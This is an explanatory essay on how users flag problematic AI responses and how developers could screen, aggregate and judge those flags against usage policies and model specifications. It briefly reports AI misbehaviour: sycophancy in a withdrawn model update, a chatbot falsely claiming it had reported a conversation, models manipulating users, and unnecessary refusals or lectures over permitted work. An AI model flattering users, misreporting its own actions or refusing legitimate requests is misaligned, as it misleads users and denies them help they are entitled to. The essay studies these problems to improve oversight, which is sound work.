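# User Flags on AI Responses as a Way to Find Rule Violations and Contested Behaviour

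## What a user flag is and what it is checked against

A user flag is a report, sent to the developer through the product, that a particular response from an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude was harmful, wrong or against the rules. Unlike the developer's tests before release and monitoring software afterwards, a flag depends on a user objecting to a response they received. That user may know something the developer does not, or may be mistaken about what the rules are.

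Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much liquid painkiller to give a four-year-old, and the response gives an adult dose. The parent checks the bottle, notices the error and taps the thumbs-down under the message. According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, the parent then chooses "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern" and follows some further prompts. The parent writes that this is the adult dose and submits the report.

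This is a general outline, not OpenAI's documented procedure. An automated step, the screen, sorts incoming flags and selects which ones a person will see. Software then groups this flag into a cluster with others about wrong doses for children and counts them. When the number or rate of flags in the cluster reaches a threshold, the developer must investigate. A reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether the response broke a rule. If it did, the developer can add a test on children's doses, retrain the model or rewrite an unclear rule. The flag can get lost at any of these steps, even though the parent was right.

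A parent who stopped after the first tap would have left only a rating, which records disapproval without a reason and can't be distinguished from the rating of someone who found the answer too long. A customer who files a support complaint wants a single case resolved, such as a refund or a broken login, and the problem may have nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

Automated safety alerts cause more confusion, partly because developers also call them flags. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it did so because automated monitoring had detected a rise in "content flags". Such monitoring finds what its builders designed it to find, though not always reliably. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined the classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of Claude,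 uses to detect harmful conversations. They often marked combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### Usage policies and rule documents

The reviewer who opens the parent's flag needs a standard to check it against, and developers publish two. The first is the usage policy, which applies to the people who use the product, and they face the penalty for a breach. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids using Claude for political campaigning, and Tamkin and colleagues describe how staff removed accounts that did so before the 2024 US elections. OpenAI considers the severity of a breach and any earlier ones when enforcing its policy, and users can appeal.

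A rule document describes how the model should behave. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Claude's constitution. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan counted OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers that had published such a document. When a response breaks one of these rules, the developer has to change the model, the product around it or the rule, because there is no account to suspend.

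A conversation can breach the usage policy, the developer's standard for the model's behaviour, or both. If someone asks for help making a bomb and the model refuses, the user may have broken the usage policy, but the model did what its developer intended. In the painkiller example, the parent did not break the policy, but the model's response was still wrong. If the model does explain how to make the bomb, the developer has to deal with the user and, separately, fix the model.

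This matters for flags because the existing reporting and detection systems lean towards the standard for users. OpenAI presents its reporting route as one for content that may violate its Terms of Use or the law. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, responses and uploads for content that may be harmful or breach the Usage Policies. A preachy or evasive response can fail the Model Spec without raising any of these concerns.

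### Violations and contested behaviour

A violation is a response that breaks a rule the developer has set for its model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response helps write the plan. OpenAI labels a response a violation if it first raises ethical questions the founder ought to consider, because the Spec tells the model to assume good intentions. A doctor who thinks no AI model should help a tobacco company might flag the compliant plan as harmful. The doctor would be describing the response accurately, but it would not be a violation because it follows the Spec.

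A response is contested when informed people disagree about whether it breaks a rule or whether the rule is right. Under the Spec, the model should be warm but should not lie, so OpenAI allows ordinary politeness but not white lies that could amount to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and work against their interests. Suppose someone pastes in a eulogy the night before a funeral and asks if it is any good, and the model praises its warmth without mentioning that it rambles. One reviewer might consider this tact, another a white lie by omission, and a third a white lie that the rule should permit. More flags about eulogies would not settle the disagreement, but they might lead OpenAI to write a clearer rule, since the company lists public feedback and ambiguities that reasonable people read differently among the usual reasons for revising the Spec.

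Even a clear rule can be hard to apply to a response read on its own. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules, which nobody can override, through those of the system, the developer (a business building on OpenAI's models) and the user, down to guidelines. Much of the Spec consists of defaults that developers or users can change. For example, a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, despite the default against abuse, so the same insult can break the rules in one conversation and follow them in another. A person who flags a response in a developer's app may never have seen the instructions behind it.

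OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a reviewer may confirm a mismatch that the company already knows about. OpenAI also keeps revising the text. Its notes list an August 2026 revision that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises, so a reviewer who reads a July flag in September could check it against a different rule from the one that applied when the user sent it.

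### From single flags to evidence about a system

A single flag on a wrong children's dose shows that one response was wrong, but someone has to combine many such flags to learn whether the model often makes this mistake. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) sets out a framework for doing this.

In the framework, the evaluated system is whatever the reports are about. The affected population is everyone who may report on it, which may include people who don't use it, such as the family of someone who talks to ChatGPT every night. People report specific experiences to a mechanism administrator, who collects and interprets the reports and combines them over time into a detailed description of how the system behaves. Certain findings lead to action.

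That last link is the demanding part, and VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, shows it most clearly. Two federal health agencies administer it. Each report names a vaccine and an adverse event, and the agencies investigate further when an event turns up more often than its baseline rate. For an AI "scribe", a product that writes up medical appointments, the administrator could be the hospital that bought it. If clinicians' notes showed that the scribe makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital would warn its staff and the vendor. Dai and colleagues also sketch a version for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI is the administrator and could, for example, return to the previous model. They call that example speculative, and they knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use for AI that met their definition.

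A user flag is a report to the developer, which both administers the reports and runs the system being evaluated. The developer knows when it shipped each update, can gather more data quickly and can fix the model. It can also define the scope too narrowly, ignore the result or keep it private. An outside administrator has little information beyond the reports and cannot change the model, but can apply press or legal pressure.

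To show the value of aggregation, Dai and colleagues compare VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns in the pooled complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. Doctors had noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of pooled VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was among younger men. The comparison is suggestive, but the two databases differ in many ways besides aggregation, including who reads them and what those readers can do.

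A single authentic transcript can be enough to prove some violations, such as a breach of OpenAI's rule that its models must never generate sexual content involving minors. Dai and colleagues accept that not every problem is statistical, but every trigger in their examples is a pattern across many reports. Their framework is better suited to recurring errors, such as a wrong dose, than to a single catastrophic response.

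### Failures nobody thought to test for

The main argument for collecting flags is that users run into failures the developer did not foresee. Tamkin and colleagues point out that tests before release cover only the issues that someone thinks to look for. OpenAI's test suite for the Spec tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI acknowledges that some rare or unfamiliar kinds of violation appear only at scale. Chan adds that tests can miss the effects of extremely long chats, and that models may become harder to test as they get better at recognising their situation.

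A failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still happen often in use. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 realistic conversations would have about a 1% chance of containing it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had just one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 1,200 times a week.

Users also know things about their own work and communities that testers do not. On this point, Dai and colleagues rely on earlier studies of "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary people probe a system and share what they find on social media. Their main example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI withdrew after users complained online about its sycophancy.

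This is decent evidence that users can find what a developer missed, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. The studies are mostly small, and one influential collection began with cases that were already high-profile. Dai and colleagues concede that sycophancy produced funny or alarming posts, and that a less dramatic failure affecting a few people might never have spread. They take this as a reason to build a proper reporting channel, which seems right, but it also means that nobody has yet shown what such a channel would catch. Chan also points out that users may not realise a model has manipulated them, a limit that better design may not remove.

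### Why other mechanisms do a different job

Public incident databases record something different from user flags. Dai and colleagues object that their entries are mostly news events involving any AI system. One entry concerns the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from how the police used the software, not from a particular output. Counting such entries gives rough frequencies for kinds of event but doesn't show how one model behaves.

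Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, concern a particular system, but the companies that run them typically resolve each bug separately and do not look for patterns across reports. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often happens before release and draws on selected groups, so the parent with the painkiller could not take part.

Anthropic's Clio comes closest, since its purpose is to reveal patterns nobody anticipated. A model summarises each conversation in a large sample, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done. Software converts the summaries into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and groups those that lie close together. A model then gives each group a title. This costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. In a trial on 19,476 synthetic transcripts, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94%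 accuracy.

Clio, though, analyses conversations in general, whether or not anyone objected to the response. If Clio grouped them by task, the parent's conversation would be grouped with all the others about children's medicines, most of which are presumably fine. Anthropic's staff could have Clio group by another attribute, such as whether the user disputed the answer, but they would have to think of that attribute first. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, and in ordinary runs it discards small groups to protect privacy. A flag can pick out one response among millions, but that advantage is lost if the developer ignores every flag that has no others like it.

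The developer will be tempted to do this because of the volume of flags. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly users sent one flag each week, the company would receive 120,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, which is a full week's work for 250 reviewers. If users flagged 1% of the cases of the failure mentioned earlier, which occurs 1,200 times a week, 12 of those 120,000 flags would be about it.

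## The reporting tool inside the product

A user who notices a bad response still has to find the reporting tool, see that it accepts that kind of complaint and describe the problem well enough for someone else to judge it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle these steps differently, which affects how many flags arrive and what a reviewer can do with them.

### How ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take a flag

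To report a message in ChatGPT, a user clicks the thumbs-down under it, goes to "Select an issue" and chooses "Safety or Legal concern", as in the painkiller example. OpenAI provides separate Report commands for shared links (conversations a user has made available to others through a web address) and for GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). Someone using a GPT can report either their conversation or the GPT as a whole. OpenAI also has a web form that accepts all of these reports.

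Google separates ratings from reports in Gemini in Workspace, the assistant inside Gmail, Docs and its other office software. "Good suggestion" and "Bad suggestion" are for general feedback. To report abuse, the user clicks "More" below the response, then "Report", selects a reason and clicks "Report" again. Google adds the prompts, the response and any documents and emails used as context to the report.

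The Gemini app works differently. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user can click "Bad response", then select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. To report a response as unlawful, the user instead opens "More" and chooses "Report legal issue".

Anthropic gives two sets of directions for reporting problems with Claude. Its *Usage Policy* asks anyone who finds an output inaccurate, biased or harmful to use the thumbs-down button, which it calls "report issues", or to email the company's user safety address. The button opens a dialog with a dropdown list of issue types and a text box, according to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a third-party walkthrough. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* instead directs safety issues to email and provides a form for content that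 breaks the company's usage policies or local law. It also describes a "report" button on shared conversations but doesn't mention the thumbs-down. An older Anthropic help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, had recommended the thumbs-down for reporting such content.

Email is a worse channel for most flags because Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, so the user has to copy out the conversation. Even then, a model can answer the same question differently the next time. People who take that trouble probably send better reports on average, but far fewer people will send one.

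### Where the button sits

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on these design choices. The researchers inspected 40 products with AI features, had 24 eBay staff evaluate a selection of the feedback tools, and tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. Each user watched a video of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or offensive response, and showed how they would report it to eBay. The test can show where people look once they have decided to complain. eBay helped fund the study, employs two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript. A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked everyone to report something, so the test can't show how many people would do so unprompted.

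Eight of the 40 products had no feedback tool. Users had more trouble finding the tool when they first had to hover over the response, hold a finger on it or open a menu. All the test participants noticed thumb icons placed below a response, but some missed icons laid over an image. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires AI apps in its Android store to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app, though a command three menus deep could satisfy that wording.

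Some users have no working feedback button. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* explains how an administrator can switch off thumbs feedback for a whole organisation on its developer platform. OpenAI says the thumbs-down appears in the Playground, where developers try out its models, only if the organisation has enabled it. Google lets people with school accounts rate a Gemini response but not add further feedback or attachments. A developer that receives no flags from a hospital or a school therefore can't conclude that nothing went wrong there.

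Each extra step also reduces the number of flags. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of the users affected by the previous section's 1,200-a-week failure tap the thumbs-down, and one in five of those chooses a reason. OpenAI would receive 48 ratings without a reason and 12 flags. If two in five finished a shorter form, OpenAI would receive 24 flags, although no more users had noticed the error. A shorter form would probably also bring in more flags about everything else.

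### One entrance for ratings and flags, or two

ChatGPT and Claude use the thumbs-down for both ratings and flags, which has the advantage that people already know the button. But when Frik and colleagues gave participants a serious scenario, such as a potentially harmful response, some initially ignored the thumbs because they thought the buttons were for voting. They looked for a report option in the menus or for customer support. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself, which is risky because ChatGPT has falsely told a user that it had reported a conversation.

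The researchers tried adding a flag icon beside the thumbs, but this did not solve the problem because some participants couldn't tell how it differed from the thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues recommend using the thumbs for all kinds of feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" command in a menu, where people with serious complaints tend to look. This seems sensible, but the study had only 13 participants, aged 36 to 70, who were thinking about shopping, which is weak evidence for a design that hundreds of millions of people might use.

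The choice also affects what the developer does with the data. A separate entrance, such as the one in Gemini in Workspace, should yield fewer submissions, most of them actual reports. A shared entrance yields a large mix of flags and ratings, so the developer has to pick out the flags. The developer may also use the ratings to train its models. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings as one cause of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

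### Fixed categories and free text

Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, part of its HAX guidance on designing AI products, lists three ways to collect a user's report: a binary rating that marks an item as inappropriate, a fixed list of reasons, and a text box. Each requires more effort from the user than the one before and gives the developer more information. Most participants in the eBay test liked having a list, and several thought a company was most likely to act on feedback that included both a category for sorting and a comment for detail.

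Participants had trouble with some of the prototype's eight options, mostly those that matter for safety. They took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Many doubted that they could judge whether something was a legal or privacy violation. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend broader options, such as "Offensive or biased" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". Users would find these easier, but the developer would have to read the comments to separate complaints about bias from complaints about insults.

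Some products leave harm, bias and offensive content off the list of options or hide them on a second screen, so users may not realise that the company wants to hear about them. Frik and colleagues suggest dropping or rewording options that few people choose, except for these categories, because a rarely used option can still provide important information. This exception is essential for a developer looking for rare violations.

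The tool also needs a category for unnecessary refusals and lectures. A founder who asked for a tobacco business plan and got a lecture has a valid complaint under OpenAI's Model Spec, but "Safety or Legal concern" is an odd category for it. Some products offer an option for this under names such as "overactive refusal", which the eBay staff considered jargon. "It refused or lectured me" would be clearer.

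A text box can catch what the list leaves out, provided people realise they can use it. The label "Do you have any other feedback?" led some participants to think the box was only for problems not on the list, so they might have ticked "inaccurate" without saying what was inaccurate. If the box is compulsory, a user who doesn't want to write may leave without sending even the vote.

Microsoft also warns that users may report content out of prejudice, for example by flagging images of same-sex couples as offensive, and advises developers to create a policy for such reports. Developers can't tell these reports apart from reports of slurs just by counting "offensive" flags.

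### One message or the whole conversation

Microsoft recommends a flag on each item of output, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each message follow that pattern. This works for an error in a single message, such as a wrong dose, but much less well for a failure that builds up over time. Suppose a model agrees a little more each night with a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them. No single message looks terrible, and a relative who reads the chat might flag the last one only because it is at the bottom. A reviewer who judged that message alone could reasonably find nothing wrong with it.

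Flagging the whole conversation creates the reverse problem, since a reviewer may have to search 200 messages for the one the user meant. A form could keep the button on the message and add a box for "the problem runs through the conversation". Few products do anything like this. Frik and colleagues found that tools for feedback on an entire chat were much rarer than those for feedback on a single text response. Even in simple features, their participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the response or to the whole feature.

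A thumbs-down in OpenAI's Playground shares the conversation up to that point, so the reviewer can see what led to the response but not whether the model later corrected itself.

### What a useful flag record contains

Suppose the parent tells the model that their daughter is four and has a fever, asks some other questions and then asks how much paracetamol to give. The table illustrates what a complete record of the flag might contain. It does not show any developer's actual format.

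| Field | Example | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | "1,000 mg of paracetamol every six hours" | What the model actually wrote, since the user may misquote it |
| Preceding turns | Three messages earlier, the parent gave the child's age | Whether the dose was wrong, since it is a normal one for an adult |
| Model version | Exact model, with the date and time | Which update introduced the error, and whether a later one has already fixed it |
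| System settings | No custom instructions, memory off, web search on | Whether an instruction, a remembered detail or a web page led to the answer |
| Rule alleged | "Inaccurate" and "harmful" | Which rule the user had in mind |
| Harm | The parent noticed before giving any medicine | Whether anyone was hurt, and how urgent the case is |
| Free text | "This is the adult dose. The bottle says 240 mg." | Which part the user disputes, and on what evidence |

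Software should fill in the first four fields, because few users know which model version they are using. Anthropic stores the whole conversation with each thumbs rating on its consumer products, along with any custom styles and preferences, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. For business products, Anthropic also lists model settings among the data stored with a rating. Only the user can supply the last three fields.

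Some fields matter more than others. A reviewer can usually work out which rule is at issue, and a parent can't reasonably be expected to cite the Model Spec. Losing the preceding turns is much worse, because without them a clear violation looks like a correct answer about adults. Without the settings, the reviewer may blame the model for following a legitimate instruction from the business whose app the parent was using.

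A field for harm is the easiest to overlook. Users give a reason on Gemini's form and describe what was unsatisfying on Claude's, so they have to volunteer what happened next. If a parent closes the app and calls an ambulance, the conversation won't show that the child went to hospital.

It is harder to decide whether reports should include source documents. Suppose someone asks Claude to summarise a contract in Google Drive and the summary gives the wrong deadline. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services unless the user has copied it into the chat, so a reviewer might see the summary without the contract and be unable to confirm the error. Google's reports from Gemini in Workspace include context documents, so a reviewer could check the deadline but would also receive a contract that the other party never agreed to share.

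### Can a language model help people report?

Since users struggle with categories, a developer might have a language model suggest one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on social media posts, using a form based on Facebook's process for reporting illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires such reports to explain why the content is illegal.

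The 450 participants, recruited in Germany, each went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. They had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post broke and explain their choice. The researchers split the participants into three groups of 150. One group had no AI help. A second saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For each person with AI help, the researchers made the assistant right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

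When the assistant was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these results favour the two-sided version if the assistant is wrong more than about 14% of the time. People were slower with the two-sided version, taking a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 for the single suggestion when the assistant was right. Errors did the most damage when the assistant suggested a plausible provision close to the correct one.

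Neither kind of help improved the written explanations. Two trained annotators rated them for depth, coverage of the legal elements and other qualities, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, including the one without AI. This is discouraging for flags on AI responses, because a reviewer can often correct a category but can't supply evidence missing from the text box. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest prompting users for missing details instead. A prompt for the parent could be "How do you know the dose is wrong?"

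The study doesn't show whether help would reduce unfounded flags. The researchers recruited 489 people and excluded 39 for technical problems or for reporting harmless posts, which removed some of the people who make unfounded flags. Also, if an assistant for AI responses runs on the same model that gave the wrong dose, it may tell the parent that the dose is fine. The experiment didn't include this problem.

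### Why people do or don't flag

Research on social media gives some idea of why people report, though the setting is different. In the studies that Sekwenz and colleagues review, users found reporting forms opaque and unlike what they expected. They were reluctant to put much effort into a report, but they wanted more finely graded options and expected platforms to act on their own initiative. Most lacked the legal knowledge to justify a report, and personal characteristics affected who flagged.

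People's reluctance to put effort into reporting probably carries over to AI products, where the consequences could be worse. Thousands of people may see an abusive post, and any of them can report it, but usually only one person sees a particular AI response, so if that person doesn't flag it, nobody will.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2025) analyse survey results about ChatGPT's feedback tool. According to Frik and colleagues' summary, the tool's design encourages simple, frequent comments on performance and discourages collective input and discussion among users. This design is better for collecting complaints about wrong facts than objections to how the model treats a group of people.

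### Whether the user hears back

Microsoft advises developers to consider how they will tell users that feedback has arrived and how they will use it. Confirming receipt is easy. In the eBay test, every participant understood that a filled-in thumb meant the company had received the feedback, and several took a short thank-you message as a sign that the company would take them seriously. Some still doubted that anyone would read what they sent. In most products the researchers examined, nothing indicated what happened to feedback after submission, and users usually couldn't look at it again.

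Telling reporters the outcome is harder, and none of the help pages described above promises it. On its reporting page, Anthropic promises reporters only one message, a warning before it stops processing notices from someone who often sends clearly unfounded ones. A parent whose flag led to a fix would hear nothing. The doctor who flagged a tobacco business plan would hear nothing either, and might go on flagging responses that follow the rules.

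Frik and colleagues recommend thanking users while making clear that an individual reply is unlikely. This is honest and takes little effort. But they did not measure whether any form of acknowledgement leads people to flag more often or more accurately, so the case for it rests on what 13 people said they liked. With an individual reply, the company could also ask a follow-up question, such as whether the child took the medicine. Some participants wanted eBay to have their user ID so that it could ask them follow-up questions.

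### What a flag reveals about the user

Asking such a question requires knowing who sent the flag, and developers often remove that link to protect privacy. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. It keeps the conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Google keeps reviewed feedback from the Gemini app for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, along with the associated conversation and personal content that Gemini took from connected apps.

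OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if users who have opted out of training send a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. It doesn't give a retention period for feedback. Frik and colleagues found that some products' feedback forms showed a privacy notice only after the user had clicked the thumb, and sometimes the vote had already been sent by then.

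Google says "specially trained teams" read the material and that human review is necessary to find and fix the problems users raise. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported content.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to describe hundreds of contractors who read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox presents these conversations as a stream of ordinary users' prompts that OpenAI uses to improve its models, and gives no indication that users had flagged them. The report is therefore evidence about human review of ChatGPT in general and doesn't establish who reads flags.

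Removing names does not remove everything that could identify a user. Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations see no usernames, but a summary of the chatbot's memories sometimes shows them what a person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI filters out personal information first, but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Flagged conversations would pose the same problem, because reviewers often need the details that identify someone.

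Most of the eBay participants, who were imagining reports about faulty product descriptions, were not very concerned about sending their user ID, and a few doubted that an option to withhold it would work. But a person who has spent an hour telling ChatGPT about an abusive partner, and then receives one dangerous piece of advice, would have to share the whole conversation to report it. Such users have good reason not to report, and their conversations are among those where a bad response could do the most harm.

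## Automated screening of incoming flags

A developer that receives 120,000 flags a week, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, relies on automated screening to select which ones people read. People won't read most of the flags it dismisses, so wrong dismissals are hard to notice.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has described several parts a screening system could use, but not how it sorts flags sent through the thumbs-down button. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that works around the clock on the highest-priority safety cases. Its analysts handle user reports and tickets, look for trends that could prompt changes to model behaviour, and identify work to automate. Some earlier step must pick out the highest-priority cases, but the advertisement doesn't describe it.

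OpenAI has also released two judge models, presented in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that read a written policy and classify messages and responses against it. TechInformed reports that they build on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner and have two limits. Conventional classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and the models can be too expensive and slow to run constantly. Cost should matter less for screening flags, because only a tiny fraction of conversations are flagged.

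OpenAI uses GPT-5 Thinking as the judge when it tests its models' compliance with the Model Spec. The judge receives the Spec, the conversation and a rubric that explains where compliance ends, then gives a score from 1 to 7 with its reasons. To check a rubric, staff write hypothetical responses, have people label them and compare the labels with the judge's scores. When the two differ, staff work out whether the rubric, the judge or the human label was wrong. OpenAI describes this as a method for testing models and doesn't mention using it on flags.

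### The steps of a screen

The following is a reasonable design for a screen, not a description of any company's system.

The screen first removes spam and reduces duplicate flags to one copy of each distinct report, with a count of the copies for the later threshold step. This step can wrongly merge reports that only look alike, such as one about a wrong paracetamol dose for a four-year-old and one about a wrong ibuprofen dose. It can also mistake a persistent user for a spammer. Anthropic's policy of eventually ignoring people who often send clearly unfounded notices saves work, but may miss a valid report from one of them.

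Next, the screen uses the flag and the conversation to assign a category, such as "medical error", which determines the rule that the judge model will apply. If the screen puts the parent's flag about the painkiller under "privacy" because it mentions a child's age, the judge may correctly find that the response broke no privacy rule, and the screen will dismiss a real violation.

Automated screening may often mislabel flags. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated pipeline and a human rater gave the same label to 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). The labels described how a model had handled a request, and the single rater saw the responses without the requests, so the result is only a rough guide to how well software would sort flags.

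The third step uses the category, the conversation and anything the user wrote about harm to estimate how severe the violation would be if the flag were correct. Tone can distort this estimate. A parent's calm flag saying "this is the adult dose" may score lower than a furious flag about a refused joke. The estimate should not factor in doubt about whether the flag is correct, because the screen accounts for that doubt separately and would otherwise count it twice.

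A judge model then compares the response with the rule and outputs a verdict or a score. It also needs the preceding turns and the system settings. It may apply the rule too literally, lack a fact it needs or lose track of a long conversation.

Finally, the screen uses the severity and the score to decide whether to send the flag to a person immediately, queue it or dismiss it. Even if both numbers are right, a badly chosen cut-off can dismiss a flag that someone should have read.

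Small losses add up across these steps. Suppose the first step keeps 99% of real violations, the second puts 97% of those in the right category, and the judge recognises 94% of what remains. The whole screen would keep 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.94, or about 90%, of real violations.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 flags, of which 2% are about real violations. The screen keeps 90% of the flags about real violations (its recall) and wrongly keeps 5% of the others.

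| | Real violations | Other flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for a person | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Dismissed | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 27% of the flags that reach a person are real violations (1,800 out of 6,700), a share called the screen's precision. It is low because unfounded flags outnumber real ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of unfounded flags that the screen lets through outnumber the 90% of real ones. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in nearly three out of four cases and might start to expect that.

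The screen still saves a lot of work. Reading 6,700 flags at five minutes each takes about 560 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all 100,000. But the 93,300 dismissed flags include 200 real violations, or about one in 467. Someone who read 100 dismissed flags at random would probably find no violations and could easily conclude that the screen was working perfectly.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge this screen. It handles 94.9% of flags correctly, but software that dismissed every flag would score 98%.

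The developer could make the screen stricter. If it kept only 1% of unfounded flags and its recall fell to 70%, reviewers would receive 2,380 flags. A much larger share of them, 59%, would be real, but the number of missed violations would triple to 600.

Searching ordinary conversations for violations is harder still, because the base rate is usually much lower when users haven't already done some of the sorting by flagging responses. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector with the same error rates as the hypothetical screen would find 90 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly select about 50,000 others.

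### When a single flag is worth reviewing

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is about a real violation, *L* the cost of missing that violation, and *c* the cost of a review. Dismissing the flag costs *L* if the violation is real and nothing if it isn't, so the expected cost of dismissal is *p* × *L*. Reviewing the flag costs *c* either way, assuming that the reviewer recognises a violation on seeing one. The developer should therefore review the flag whenever:

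*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of real violations, a review prevents less harm, and the cut-off rises to *c* / (*r* × *L*).

The cut-off depends on *L*, the cost of missing a violation, so it has to differ by severity. Suppose a review costs $5, and the developer puts the cost of missing an unwanted lecture about tobacco at $50 and the cost of missing a wrong dose for a child at $50,000. The developer should then review a flag about a lecture if the chance of a violation is above 10%, and a flag about a dose if the chance is above 0.01%.

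A single cut-off would not work for both dose flags and complaints about tone. At 10%, the screen would dismiss a dose flag with a 9% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of $4,500 to save $5. At 0.01%, it would send people nearly every complaint about tone.

We can use the same rule to judge the dismissals in the worked example, where a dismissed flag had, on average, a 0.21% chance of being a real violation. If all the dismissed flags were about lectures, the expected loss would be about 11 cents per flag, and dismissing them would be right. The expected loss would rise to about $107 per flag if they were all about children's doses, and someone should have read every one.

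Both inputs are hard to estimate. *L* should include harm to later users who run into the same fault, so the first flag about an unknown fault is worth far more than the five-hundredth about a known one. *p* has to be a probability, but a judge's score from 1 to 7 isn't one. To convert a score to a probability, the developer would need to have people label a sample of flags at each score in each category and count how many are violations. A score of 3 might mean a 1% chance of a violation for harassment and a 20% chance for medical errors.

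### How accurately judge models apply written rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. It split the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and generated 20 prompts for each. A judge model assessed each response using the relevant statement and examples of good and bad responses. When each developer's own model was the judge, the pass rates were 81.6% for Anthropic's model, 75.9% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's.

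These pass rates don't measure the judges' accuracy, and a lenient judge would raise them. For a screen, the more useful finding is a mistake that Ahmed and colleagues noticed when they read the judges' explanations. One OpenAI rule required the model to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models gave instructions for CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant because they applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose. The rule is partly at fault, which a reviewer might have noticed but a screen would not have detected.

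Different judges also apply the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models assessed 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% as problematic, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for OpenAI's o3. Any two models agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. Overall agreement among the three was 0.42 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than from oversights. Changing only the judge could therefore make a screen keep about a third more flags.

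Comparisons of judge models with human labels give very mixed results. The best case is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which six people labelled responses as violations or not, with two people on each of 90 cases. On that set of rules, the judge model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%).

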